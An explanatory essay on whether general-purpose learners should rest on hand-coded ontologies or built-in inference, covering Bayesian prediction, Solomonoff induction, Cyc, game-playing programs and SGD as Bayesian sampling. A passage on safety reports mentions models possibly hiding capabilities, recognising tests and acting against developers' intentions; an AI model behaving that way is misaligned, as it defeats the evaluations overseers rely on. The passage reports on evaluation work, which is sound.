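# Inference models or hand-coded ontologies as the basis of general-purpose learners

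## What can a designer build into a general-purpose learner?

A general-purpose learner is a computer system that learns to predict or act in many domains, rather than do one fixed task such as reading postcodes. Its designer has to decide what to build in before it receives any data. One option is a hand-coded ontology. An ontology describes the kinds of things that exist, their properties and their relations, such as solid objects, their weights and materials, and the people who own them. It is hand-coded if people write it and fix it in the system before learning starts. The other option is an inference model, a built-in procedure for turning evidence into predictions, with no fixed list of what exists. The system then has to learn its own description of the world.

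Either way, the system ends up with a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict how the world will change. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out actions before taking them. Researchers still disagree about what such a model should represent, how much of it should be innate, and how anyone would detect one inside a trained system. The disagreement bears on safety because an engineer can read a hand-coded ontology line by line, but a learned world model is usually stored as millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read that way.

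### A cup on the counter

Suppose a household robot must predict whether a cup will break if it falls off the kitchen counter.

An engineer can give a robot hand-coded rules for predicting whether a falling cup will break. The rules sort cups into four materials (glass, ceramic, plastic, metal) and floors into hard and soft. A glass or ceramic cup that lands on a hard floor breaks with probability 0.9, and in every other case the probability is 0.05. Suppose the robot's camera detects a glossy white cup above a tiled floor, and the software classifies the cup as ceramic and forecasts a 0.9 probability of breaking. The cup is actually melamine, a hard plastic that looks like china, and it survives two falls. The forecast for the third fall is still 0.9 because the system can't change its rules in response to outcomes. The forecast will stay wrong until the engineer intervenes.

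A Bayesian version of the robot has three rival hypotheses about the cups in this set instead of a list of materials. A hypothesis is a candidate description specific enough to give every possible observation a probability. Each fall breaks a cup with probability 0.9 if the cups are "fragile", 0.5 if they are "middling" and 0.1 if they are "tough". The robot's prior, meaning the probabilities it gives these hypotheses before any evidence, is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. Its posterior is the probabilities it gives them after taking the evidence into account.

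Bayes' rule connects the two. In words, a hypothesis gains or loses in proportion to how probable it made the thing that actually happened. In symbols, for a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

P(h) is the prior and P(h | d) is the posterior. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability of the data if h is true. P(d) is the sum of P(d | h) × P(h) over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant also write the rule as odds in *Bayesian models and neural networks*, which is often easier to think with. In this form, the posterior odds between two hypotheses are the prior odds times the ratio of their likelihoods. If a tough cup has a 0.9 chance of surviving a fall and a fragile cup has a 0.1 chance, one survival multiplies the odds of tough against fragile by nine.

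To forecast the next fall the robot does not pick the likeliest hypothesis. It averages the forecasts of all three, weighting each by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

P(next | d) = Σ P(next | h) × P(h | d), summed over every h.

Before any fall, this comes to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62. Then a cup falls and survives. Multiplying the priors by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 gives 0.05, 0.15 and 0.18, and dividing each by their total, 0.38, gives the posterior. The table shows the calculation for three falls, with rounded figures.

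| Evidence so far | Fragile | Middling | Tough | Forecast that the next cup breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| One survives | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| A second survives | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| A third breaks | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

This robot has little trouble with the melamine cups that the rules fail on. The theorem behind this, which Sterkenburg (2026) states in general form in *Solomonoff Induction*, is that if the process that generates the data is among the hypotheses, then with probability 1 the averaged forecasts converge on the true probabilities.

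That condition can fail, though. Suppose the cups are ordinary china, half the falls end on a rug and half on tiles, and the cups always survive the rug and always break on the tiles. None of the three hypotheses includes the floor. After enough falls, the robot becomes nearly certain that the cups are middling and forecasts a 0.5 chance of breaking every time, which is no help on either surface. This is called misspecification, meaning that no hypothesis the learner considers is true. The rule-based robot does much better here because its engineer included floors.

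### A difference of degree

Both robots use inference and a hand-coded ontology. The rule-based robot has to infer from camera pixels that a cup is "ceramic". If the image leaves it 80% sure of ceramic and 20% sure of plastic, the sensible forecast for the probability of breaking on tiles is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73, a posterior predictive computed over hand-written categories. The Bayesian robot's ontology came from its designer, who supplied "cup", "fall" and "break", decided that three numbers were enough to describe crockery, and did not include the floor in the model.

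A designer could try to avoid such choices by admitting every hypothesis a computer can express, which is close to what the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. His proposal relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that makes a given universal computer (one able to run any program) produce a given object. A million repetitions of "01" have very low complexity because a one-line loop prints them, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The Solomonoff prior gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, excluding any program that only adds bits to one already counted. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction from that prior, and mathematicians have proved bounds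 on its total error when the data come from any computable process.

Sterkenburg doubts that this removes the designer's choices, because the prior depends on which universal computer the designer picks, and that choice determines what counts as simple. Switching computers changes Kolmogorov complexities by at most a constant, but the constant depends on the pair of computers, and for any one string the difference can be arbitrarily large.

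The other problem is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that any computable substitute fails on some computable sequence. For any computable predictor of binary sequences, one can write a program that computes the predictor's forecast for each next bit and then outputs a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of 0.5 or less. The resulting sequence is computable because a program generates it, but the predictor never converges on it.

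Solomonoff recommended his theory of induction as a "gold standard" for real systems to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that this advice has almost no content, because for any computable prediction method one can find a universal computer that makes the method count as an approximation. They agree on the mathematics but disagree about its use as a guide. Either way, a designer can be fairly confident that every learner that can run has an inductive bias, a set of assumptions under which it learns well in some worlds and badly in others. In a hand-coded ontology, much of that bias is written out explicitly. In a prior, it is a set of weights over hypotheses, and in a neural network it is harder to locate.

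A neural network consists of simple units joined by numerical weights, which training adjusts to reduce the network's errors. In one simple case, described by Griffiths and colleagues, a network's calculation is identical to a Bayesian one. Objects belong to one of two classes and have several yes-or-no features, each independent of the others once the class is known. The logarithm of the posterior odds is then a constant plus a contribution from each feature. A network with a single layer of weights adds up its inputs in the same way, and its output function converts the sum into a probability, so with suitable weights its output is the posterior probability. Nobody has found such an exact match for the large networks in use today, and researchers disagree about whether a looser one holds.

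### Four positions

Some researchers would write the ontology by hand. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, used a handcrafted model of blocks on a table to answer questions about them. Cyc, begun in 1984, aimed to build a handcrafted model of common sense in general. For the cup, engineers would keep adding materials, floors and exceptions until the rules covered the kitchen.

Others would build in explicit inference and let the system learn the contents. In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu propose separating the world model from an inference machine and learning both. They want the world model to be compact, because real data are limited and a large model can easily overfit by memorising accidents of its data. The inference machine can be enormous. Their example is Go, whose few rules make a tiny world model, though champion-level play takes a very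 large network. That network would learn by amortised inference, in which training teaches it to give in one pass the answer that a slow search would reach. Its practice questions come from the world model, so training can continue after the real data run out. A robot built this way would learn a small theory of falling crockery, track its uncertainty about the theory, and train a fast network to answer questions from it.

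A third group would train an ordinary network on a lot of data and hold that the result already approximates inference, even if nothing in the system looks like Bayes' rule. Griffiths and colleagues describe how the equivalent of a prior could guide learning without any explicit Bayesian step. Google DeepMind and OpenAI are making a related bet, according to Quanta Magazine, that a world model will form inside a network by itself, given enough video, simulation and text. The robot would watch millions of clips of falling objects, and its engineers would not specify any hypotheses.

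The remaining position is to have a learner write a world model that people can read, such as a program, a set of equations or a causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects). For the cup, the learner might produce a graph with arrows to "breaks" from material and height. A person reading the graph could notice that it left out the floor. Some research groups combine these positions. Bengio and Hu, for example, cite work that uses networks to model the posterior over causal graphs, and they allow that part of a learned world model might be formal or verbal.

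### What somebody else can check

A checkable property is a claim about a system that someone other than its maker can confirm or refute by proof, calculation or a defined test. The rule-based robot has four materials and two kinds of floor, so an inspector can list all eight cases and read off every forecast. The Bayesian robot's forecast is always an average of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which proves that it stays between 0.1 and 0.9 whatever the robot observes. This doesn't prove that the forecast is accurate. If the robot is given steel cups that never break, it will always forecast at least a 10% chance of breakage.

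If the robot runs on a large trained network, an inspector will probably have to drop a thousand cups and compare the robot's forecasts with the results. That is a good test, but only for similar cups. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes a post in which the AI developer Anthropic makes the same point about its own field: "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (an eval is a test of a model's behaviour).

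The strongest AI systems of 2026 are large trained networks, and the case for their safety rests on tests and expert judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a prominent example. Part of it covers misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that capabilities will change suddenly with scale and that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

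METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and to alignment training, which tries to make a model's aims match its developers' intentions. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

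Limited capability is a good reason to call a system safe, and outsiders can test for it, at least if the model is not hiding what it can do. But this reason stops applying as systems improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covers the danger that AI takes over AI research. It again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. On the same day, METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from the models themselves. Outsiders cannot check that estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

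## What came of writing ontologies by hand?

Hand-coding worked well enough for SHRDLU's tabletop. The program could determine whether a pyramid can support a block because its author, Terry Winograd, had described the shapes and how they stack. Quanta Magazine reports that handcrafted models of this kind did not scale up to realistic settings, and that by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on world models altogether. Brooks held that "the world is its own best model". On this view, an internal description only hinders a robot, because it can look at the counter again whenever it needs to find the cup.

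Douglas Lenat, who left a post at Stanford to start Cyc, thought AI programs failed because they knew too little. Lenat (1995) argued that learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows. To understand "the box is in the pen", a program has to know that boxes fit in animal pens but not in writing pens. Without such knowledge it can't understand text, so it can't learn these facts by reading. His solution was to "prime the pump" by hand-writing roughly a million axioms, which are statements the program accepts without proof. According to Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a critical history of the project, Lenat expected that once this was done, Cyc would learn by reading and then by running its own experiments.

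### How Cyc reasons

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) is the fullest late defence of the project. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long criticised systems that rely on neural networks alone. The paper describes how Cyc's engineers began with simple records that gave each concept a list of slots to fill in, and found that these could not express much of what people say to each other. By the late 1980s they had moved to a logical language called CycL.

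CycL includes first-order logic, which has variables and the quantifiers "for every" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). An engineer can use these to distinguish sentences that look alike in English. "Every Swede has a king" means ∃x ∀y King(x, y), one king for all Swedes, while "Every Swede has a mother" means ∀y ∃x Mother(x, y), a mother for each. CycL also allows statements about other statements, so an engineer can write down what one government hopes another government believes.

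Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc can work out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc needs some common-sense axioms: a daughter is one's child, people love their children, a first step is a significant accomplishment, someone who sees an event knows who did what, learning that a loved one has accomplished something makes a person happy, and happy people smile. To test whether the person is smiling, Cyc assumes the opposite and combines statements in pairs. The first two axioms give "people love their daughters", and applying that to the scene gives "this person loves this girl". After about half a dozen more steps, Cyc derives a contradiction and concludes that the person is smiling. It can print the steps in stilted English as an explanation, with the origin of every premise.

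An auditor can check each step of such a chain, which is an advantage over a network's unexplained answer. But the premises are only true by default, since some parents don't love their children. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps, and they concede that long chains of usually-true steps can go wrong. If each step held 99% of the time, independently, all hundred would hold only 37% of the time. The conclusion might still be true when a step fails, but a chain that looks valid is weaker evidence than it appears.

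Cyc handles exceptions by collecting arguments for and against each answer and applying rules about which to prefer. In Lenat and Marcus's example, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, where most residents speak Basque at home, although most Spaniards speak Spanish. Cyc prefers the more specific argument, that Fred speaks Basque. This method needs no figures more precise than "most", which is useful when nobody has them. But it has nothing like the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, which determine how much each new observation changes a belief.

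Some statements are true in one setting and false in another, so Cyc stores its axioms in contexts, called microtheories, that each have shared assumptions, such as a year, a place or a work of fiction. Cyc can name several Jedi in its *Star Wars* context and answer that there are none in its real-world context, without contradicting itself. Contexts inherit axioms from broader ones. The context for Canadian professional hockey, for example, inherits those about hockey, professional sports and Canadian sports. Axioms stay short because they don't have to repeat assumptions such as "in the year 2023", but engineers must write rules about when a conclusion carries over from one context to another. Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts in 2023.

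### Writing the inference by hand as well

Cyc needed more than a large ontology and a single general procedure for reasoning with it. Its theorem prover could in principle work on any CycL statement, but it was too slow to be practical. The engineers therefore stored the same knowledge in several redundant forms and wrote specialised reasoners for them. One reasoner handles relations that chain together, such as physical location. It works out all the chains in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way in a single step. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow on a new task, the team showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they reached the answer in fewer steps, and often wrote another reasoner based on what they said.

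Lenat added in a footnote that over a million queries in a row had reached the general theorem prover as a last resort and timed out. The team had quietly turned it off about ten years before he wrote this, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to combine a rich hand-coded ontology with a single, clean inference model. In Cyc, people ended up writing much of the inference by hand too, one type of problem at a time.

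The axioms took longer. Cyc's staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the wet head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns don't. The ontologist would generalise this as far as it stayed true by default, perhaps to "animals have heads", and then add that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse. A good generalisation saved a lot of work. Recording that no moose is a mouse, and so on for the 10,000 most common types of living thing, would take about a hundred million rules. Instead, the team imported the Linnaean classification and wrote a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other.

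Liu puts Cyc's total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Each assertion therefore cost nearly $7 and took about eight minutes of labour, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. At $7 an assertion is quite cheap, so the price probably did not stop Cyc. Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to continue the work, tried larger teams, it usually got less done in total because the work lost coherence.

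### Why Cyc did not become a general learner

Cyc found paying users. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among Cyc's clients, for work on terrorism, insider trading and databases. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how doctors at the Cleveland Clinic could ask for "patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" to recruit for a study. The system was meant to explain why it had chosen each patient. Engineers first had to add new medical knowledge and a new interface.

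A more interesting project with the clinic started from statistical correlations between patients' mutations and their diseases, most of which were noise. For each correlation, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain it, such as one from a gene to a protein to a reaction and eventually to early osteoporosis. The chain usually implied something else that researchers could look up, such as slightly raised vitamin D. The ontology thus helped to filter hypotheses generated by statistics. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many of the explanations held up.

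Cyc never reached the stage of learning for itself. In 2023, nearly four decades after the project began, people still checked each axiom by hand before adding it. Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc and argues that its known commercial uses relied on standard methods that firms such as Oracle and IBM also sell. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, that it was often too slow, and that it understood English much less well than ChatGPT.

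The last of these is the most damaging, because Cyc was supposed to learn by reading. Lenat had argued that a program needs a vast stock of hand-written common sense before it can learn from text. Language models learned from text without one, and they now routinely resolve ambiguities like the box in the pen. As a remedy, Lenat and Marcus proposed a hybrid in which a language model translates English into CycL and Cyc checks the result. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, it produced a formula in which the date touched the object. They still thought that repairing the garbled formula might be easier for Cyc than starting from English alone.

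The value of the axioms themselves is harder to judge. Liu blames Cycorp's secrecy and insularity for making matters worse, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to the approach, suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research, possibly because it was closed. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc early on, told Stanford Magazine that its techniques for representing context and reasoning at scale have spread widely. So Cyc is strong evidence that accumulating hand-written knowledge does not eventually produce self-directed learning, but it leaves largely open whether such knowledge would help a system that learns in some other way.

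### Chess and Go

Games give a cleaner comparison, because programs with different designs can play each other. The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating. A player rated D points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game on average, counting a draw as half. With a 100-point lead, that is 64%.

A traditional chess program searches through possible moves and countermoves, then applies a hand-written evaluation to the positions it reaches. The evaluation might count a pawn as 1 and a rook as 5, with adjustments for factors such as an exposed king. Stockfish, the leading program of this kind, had been refined this way for years by 2017, when DeepMind introduced AlphaZero. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules but no advice on how to play. It played against itself, and a neural network learned from those games to estimate who was winning and which moves were worth considering.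 *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish. It still won 28 games out of 100, drew 72 and lost none, a lead of about 100 Elo points.

Chess programmers objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, which had little memory and a fixed minute for every move. The objection seems to have been partly right, but AlphaZero also won a longer match that DeepMind published in 2018, played under conditions closer to a tournament's. It won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6, a lead of roughly 50 Elo points.

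According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, no scientist was able to find successful hand-written heuristics for Go. AlphaGo learned from databases of games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself. AlphaZero made no use of the symmetries of the Go board, but it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The textbook credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-player can be both general and strong.

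In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions and kept their fast search. In their tests this gained around 80 to 90 Elo points, a very large jump for a mature program, and they said the new release would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous one. The first networks learned from positions that the old Stockfish had scored with its hand-written evaluation, which the developers removed entirely in 2024.

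These results concern judgement more than ontology. AlphaZero did not have to discover that bishops exist or that they move diagonally, because the rules gave it a perfect world model. DeepMind's later program MuZero weakens this objection, because it matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go while planning with a model of the game that it had learned. But unlike a kitchen, a game still has a fixed set of moves, a clear winner and as many practice rounds as computing resources allow.

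### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) uses games as part of a broader argument. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), also discusses speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and computer vision, where deep learning replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features. In each field, he argues, researchers build in what they know, which helps in the short term, but progress levels off and a method that makes better use of computation eventually overtakes their approach. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation, which makes vastly more of it available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

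Sutton concludes that designers should build in only search and learning, the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with more computation. He would leave out even simple ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", because the real world's complexity is endless and a learner should discover it. This advice rules out a hand-coded ontology almost completely, but it doesn't require Bayesian inference, since any learning method that scales would do.

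His chess example is less clear-cut than he suggests. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on both massive search and a hand-designed evaluation with about 8,000 features. It took another two decades for learning to replace that human knowledge.

Although Brooks had himself rejected explicit world models, he disagreed with Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, published within days. He argues that Sutton ignores the human work that goes into learning systems. The image-recognition networks of the time were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small filter across the whole picture. People had designed them that way because an object can appear anywhere in the frame, and learning this from scratch would take far more computation. People also labelled the training images and chose the networks' architecture. Brooks says the networks still lacked some structure,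 such as colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour in different light. A network without it read a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. He says no human makes this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

In 2020, a team at Google ran an approximate test of the first point. Their vision transformer cuts an image into patches and has very little built-in knowledge of how images are laid out. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on as many as 300 million. Both sides were therefore partly right, since built-in structure helps a lot when data are scarce but can become a handicap when there is enough data.

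Brooks also argued that using this much computing would be unsustainable, since progress in chips was slowing and a self-driving car's computers already used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. His argument was wrong as a forecast that training would soon stop scaling, because companies spent much more. His point about limited resources still applies to a small robot or a university department.

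Marcus similarly argued in a 2018 essay that AlphaZero's success did not show that a blank slate is enough, because its designers had built in the rules and a sophisticated tree search. Sutton could accept most of this, since search is one of the two things he wants built in. Their main disagreement is about content, such as whether a learner should start with the idea of an object.

### Core knowledge and AXIOM

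The case for building in objects comes largely from psychology. Elizabeth Spelke and other developmental psychologists argue that infants have core knowledge, a small set of early expectations about objects, agents, number and space. For example, babies seem to expect an object to hold together and to keep existing when out of sight. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and co-authors proposed giving machines similar starting points, in the form of intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. Their main argument was that people learn from far less data than machines do. A network learning the Atari game *Frostbite* had 924 hours of play, while the human player it was compared with had two.

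That gap has since narrowed without core knowledge. In 2023, a network called BBF reached human-level scores on average across a standard set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It scored poorly on some of them, but the *Frostbite* comparison is no longer evidence that learning this quickly requires a built-in concept of objects.

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a system from the company VERSES that has general assumptions about objects built in. It resembles the Bayesian robot with its three hypotheses about cups, except that it can add hypotheses as it goes. AXIOM assumes that the screen contains objects, that objects come in types, and that they move in simple ways and affect each other. These assumptions don't specify which objects a game contains or what they do.

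Each of these assumptions is a mixture model, which explains data as a blend of several clusters. The first groups pixels into objects. The second sorts objects into types by colour and shape. The third breaks motion into simple patterns, such as falling or moving at a steady speed. The fourth uses the player's action and the objects nearby to predict which pattern will come next and whether there will be a reward. AXIOM updates these models by approximate Bayesian inference as each frame arrives, adding a cluster when the existing ones fit a new observation poorly. It chooses actions that are likely to bring reward or information. The system uses no neural network and doesn't store old frames to train on again.

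AXIOM's developers tested it on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten simple games, each limited to 10,000 steps of play. They compared it with BBF and with DreamerV3, which learns a world model inside a neural network. AXIOM matched or exceeded the average reward of both on every game, using about a tenth as many parameters or fewer. People can also inspect what it has learned, since its clusters correspond to things like "small red object" and "falls".

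This is good evidence that a thin ontology saves data when it fits the world. But the same team designed the games and the learner, and the games consist of plain coloured shapes that fit AXIOM's assumptions very well. The limit of 10,000 steps also favours whichever system starts with the most knowledge, and BBF was designed for ten times as many. AXIOM's developers acknowledge that they engineered its core assumptions, and they name Atari and *Minecraft* as future work. Until someone tries AXIOM on richer games, its results are compatible with Sutton's account, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and holds a system back later.

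### A new shared resource, and the systems of late 2026

Some researchers still want a resource like Cyc, but open. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of more than 50 researchers and calls for a public body of curated knowledge that people can examine and verify. It would cover basics such as time, space, actions and causes, as well as specialist fields. Engineers would be able to install a module as easily as a software library, and each item would come with its source and the context in which it applies.

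Chaudhri and colleagues avoid some of Cyc's choices. They don't want contributors to spend time debating the ideal representation, so they would accept several, including logical rules, probabilistic causal models and even unambiguous natural language. They would judge the resource partly by whether it improves performance on practical tasks, the kind of evidence Cyc never made public. But they admit there is still no easy way to translate between representations, and a resource that uses many of them could end up as a set of modules that don't work together.

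Their strongest examples are tasks like income tax calculations, where the rules already exist and errors are expensive. Another example, that people easily beat chatbots at basic arithmetic, is now dated. They also suggest that language models could help write the knowledge, an approach they call under-explored. Nirenburg, Krishnaswamy and McShane (2023), in *Hybrid Machine Learning/Knowledge Base Systems Learning through Natural Language Dialogue*, had already tried a small version. Their agent starts with a hand-built ontology of about 160,000 simple statements. When it encounters an unknown term such as "systemic sclerosis", it creates a provisional concept under "autoimmune disease". The plan is for the agent to fill in the rest from sentences that a language model generates. Their experiment covered only blocks and balls, and they warn that the model's sentences may be false, so people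 might still have to check the results.

The large trained networks that lead the field in late 2026 have no hand-coded ontology, and they clearly surpass Cyc in breadth and ability. They often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous mathematical conjectures. The failures that Lenat and Marcus listed in 2023, such as ChatGPT's inability to say whether Romeo dies in *Romeo and Juliet*, are weak evidence about these systems.

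Reliability is less settled. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to give directions in Manhattan. Its routes were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers closed 1% of the streets. A program with an ordinary street map would have found a way round. The model was much weaker than today's best, but it clearly made good predictions without a coherent map.

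Mathematics is the field where trained networks now work most closely with hand-written logic. A model can write its proof in the language of Lean, a program that checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model. Lean resembles the checking half of Lenat and Marcus's hybrid, except that the part readers have to trust is a small set of inference rules and contains no common sense.

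## Is training a neural network a form of Bayesian inference?

Nobody writes Bayes' rule into an ordinary neural network, yet trained networks often predict well on data they have never seen. This is surprising because they usually have far more weights than training examples, so they can fit the examples in many ways. Suppose a network correctly sorts every image in its training set into two classes. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label 100 new images, and a large network could produce nearly any of them while still fitting the training set. More than half of these labellings get between 47 and 53 of the new images wrong, but on easy tasks trained networks typically get only one or two wrong.

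Training must therefore favour some functions over others, where a function assigns an output to every input. Some researchers argue that this preference is approximately Bayesian, with a prior that exists before training begins.

### A prior made of random weights

Training usually starts from random weights. Each setting of the weights makes the network compute some function, so choosing them at random gives every function f a prior probability, P(f), which is the chance that an untrained network computes it. P(f) can also be pictured as a volume, the share of all possible weight settings that produce f.

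If the training labels contain no noise, the likelihood is 1 for a function that matches every training example and 0 for any other, so Bayes' rule discards the functions that don't match and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. In principle, one could sample from this posterior by repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping the networks that fit the examples. If 1,000 networks fit, and 900 of them computed function A, 90 function B and 10 function C, the estimated posterior probabilities would be 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01.

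Real training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small batch of examples, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The claim is that SGD, run from many random starting points, will still end at A about 90% of the time, at B 9% and at C 1%. The intuition is that a function with a larger volume is a bigger target, so more starting points lead to it.

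Even if this is exactly right, a trained network is like one draw from the posterior, while a Bayesian forecast averages over all of it. After one cup survived, the Bayesian robot's forecast was 0.36, but a robot that drew one hypothesis from the same posterior would forecast 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. Engineers can get closer to the average with a deep ensemble, in which they train several networks from different starting points and average their outputs.

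### Why simple functions might take up more room

If a function takes up a large volume of weight space, many weights can change without affecting it, so a short description of the function can leave them out. If the volume is tiny, nearly every weight has to be set precisely, and the full list of weights may be the shortest description.

The Levin bound, named after the mathematician Leonid Levin, makes this more precise. Give every function a code word, with shorter words for more probable functions. A function with probability 1/1,024 needs about 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024. A program can then reconstruct any function from its code word and a description of the network. The function's Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length of its shortest program, is therefore at most −log₂ P(f) + c, where c is the cost of describing the network. Rearranging gives

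P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

This upper limit rules out a large volume for complex functions, but it doesn't guarantee one for simple functions. A network that gave every function the same volume would also satisfy it. The proof also assumes a finite set of weight settings. Computers store weights to a finite number of digits, but Joar Skalse, one of the researchers behind the Bayesian account, treats the bound as support for an intuition, not as a theorem about real networks. The case for that account therefore rests mainly on experiments.

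### Comparing SGD with the posterior

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated both probabilities for the same functions. To estimate the SGD probability, they trained a network between 10,000 and a million times, each time from new random weights, and usually stopped as soon as it fit the training set perfectly. After each run, they recorded the network's labels on a small test set, usually of 100 items. They counted two networks as computing the same function if they labelled every test item the same way.

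The posterior was harder to estimate because almost no random network fits thousands of images, so they used a Gaussian process instead. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, and the architecture determines how the outputs are correlated. Conditioning this distribution on the training labels requires only standard algebra, and each draw from the result gives a complete set of test labels. This needs no further approximation when the training objective is squared error, but cross-entropy, the more usual objective for classification, requires one that makes the estimates less accurate.

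The datasets were handwritten digits (odd against even), pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements of the ionosphere. In the main test, a fully connected network learned from 10,000 digits. The average posterior probability over all possible functions was about 10^−30, but a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the total probability under both SGD and the posterior. For these functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Functions found by both methods made up 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues also found good correlations between the two probabilities for other networks and variants of SGD.

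The agreement was much weaker when they randomised 20% of the digits' training labels. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the posterior, but only 24.3% of SGD's probability, and SGD's error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior. They argue that the posterior favours good functions much less strongly when the labels are noisy, so the optimiser's biases matter more. The results are strong evidence about wide networks on easy, clean data. They are weaker evidence about harder problems, partly because doubling the size of the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed.

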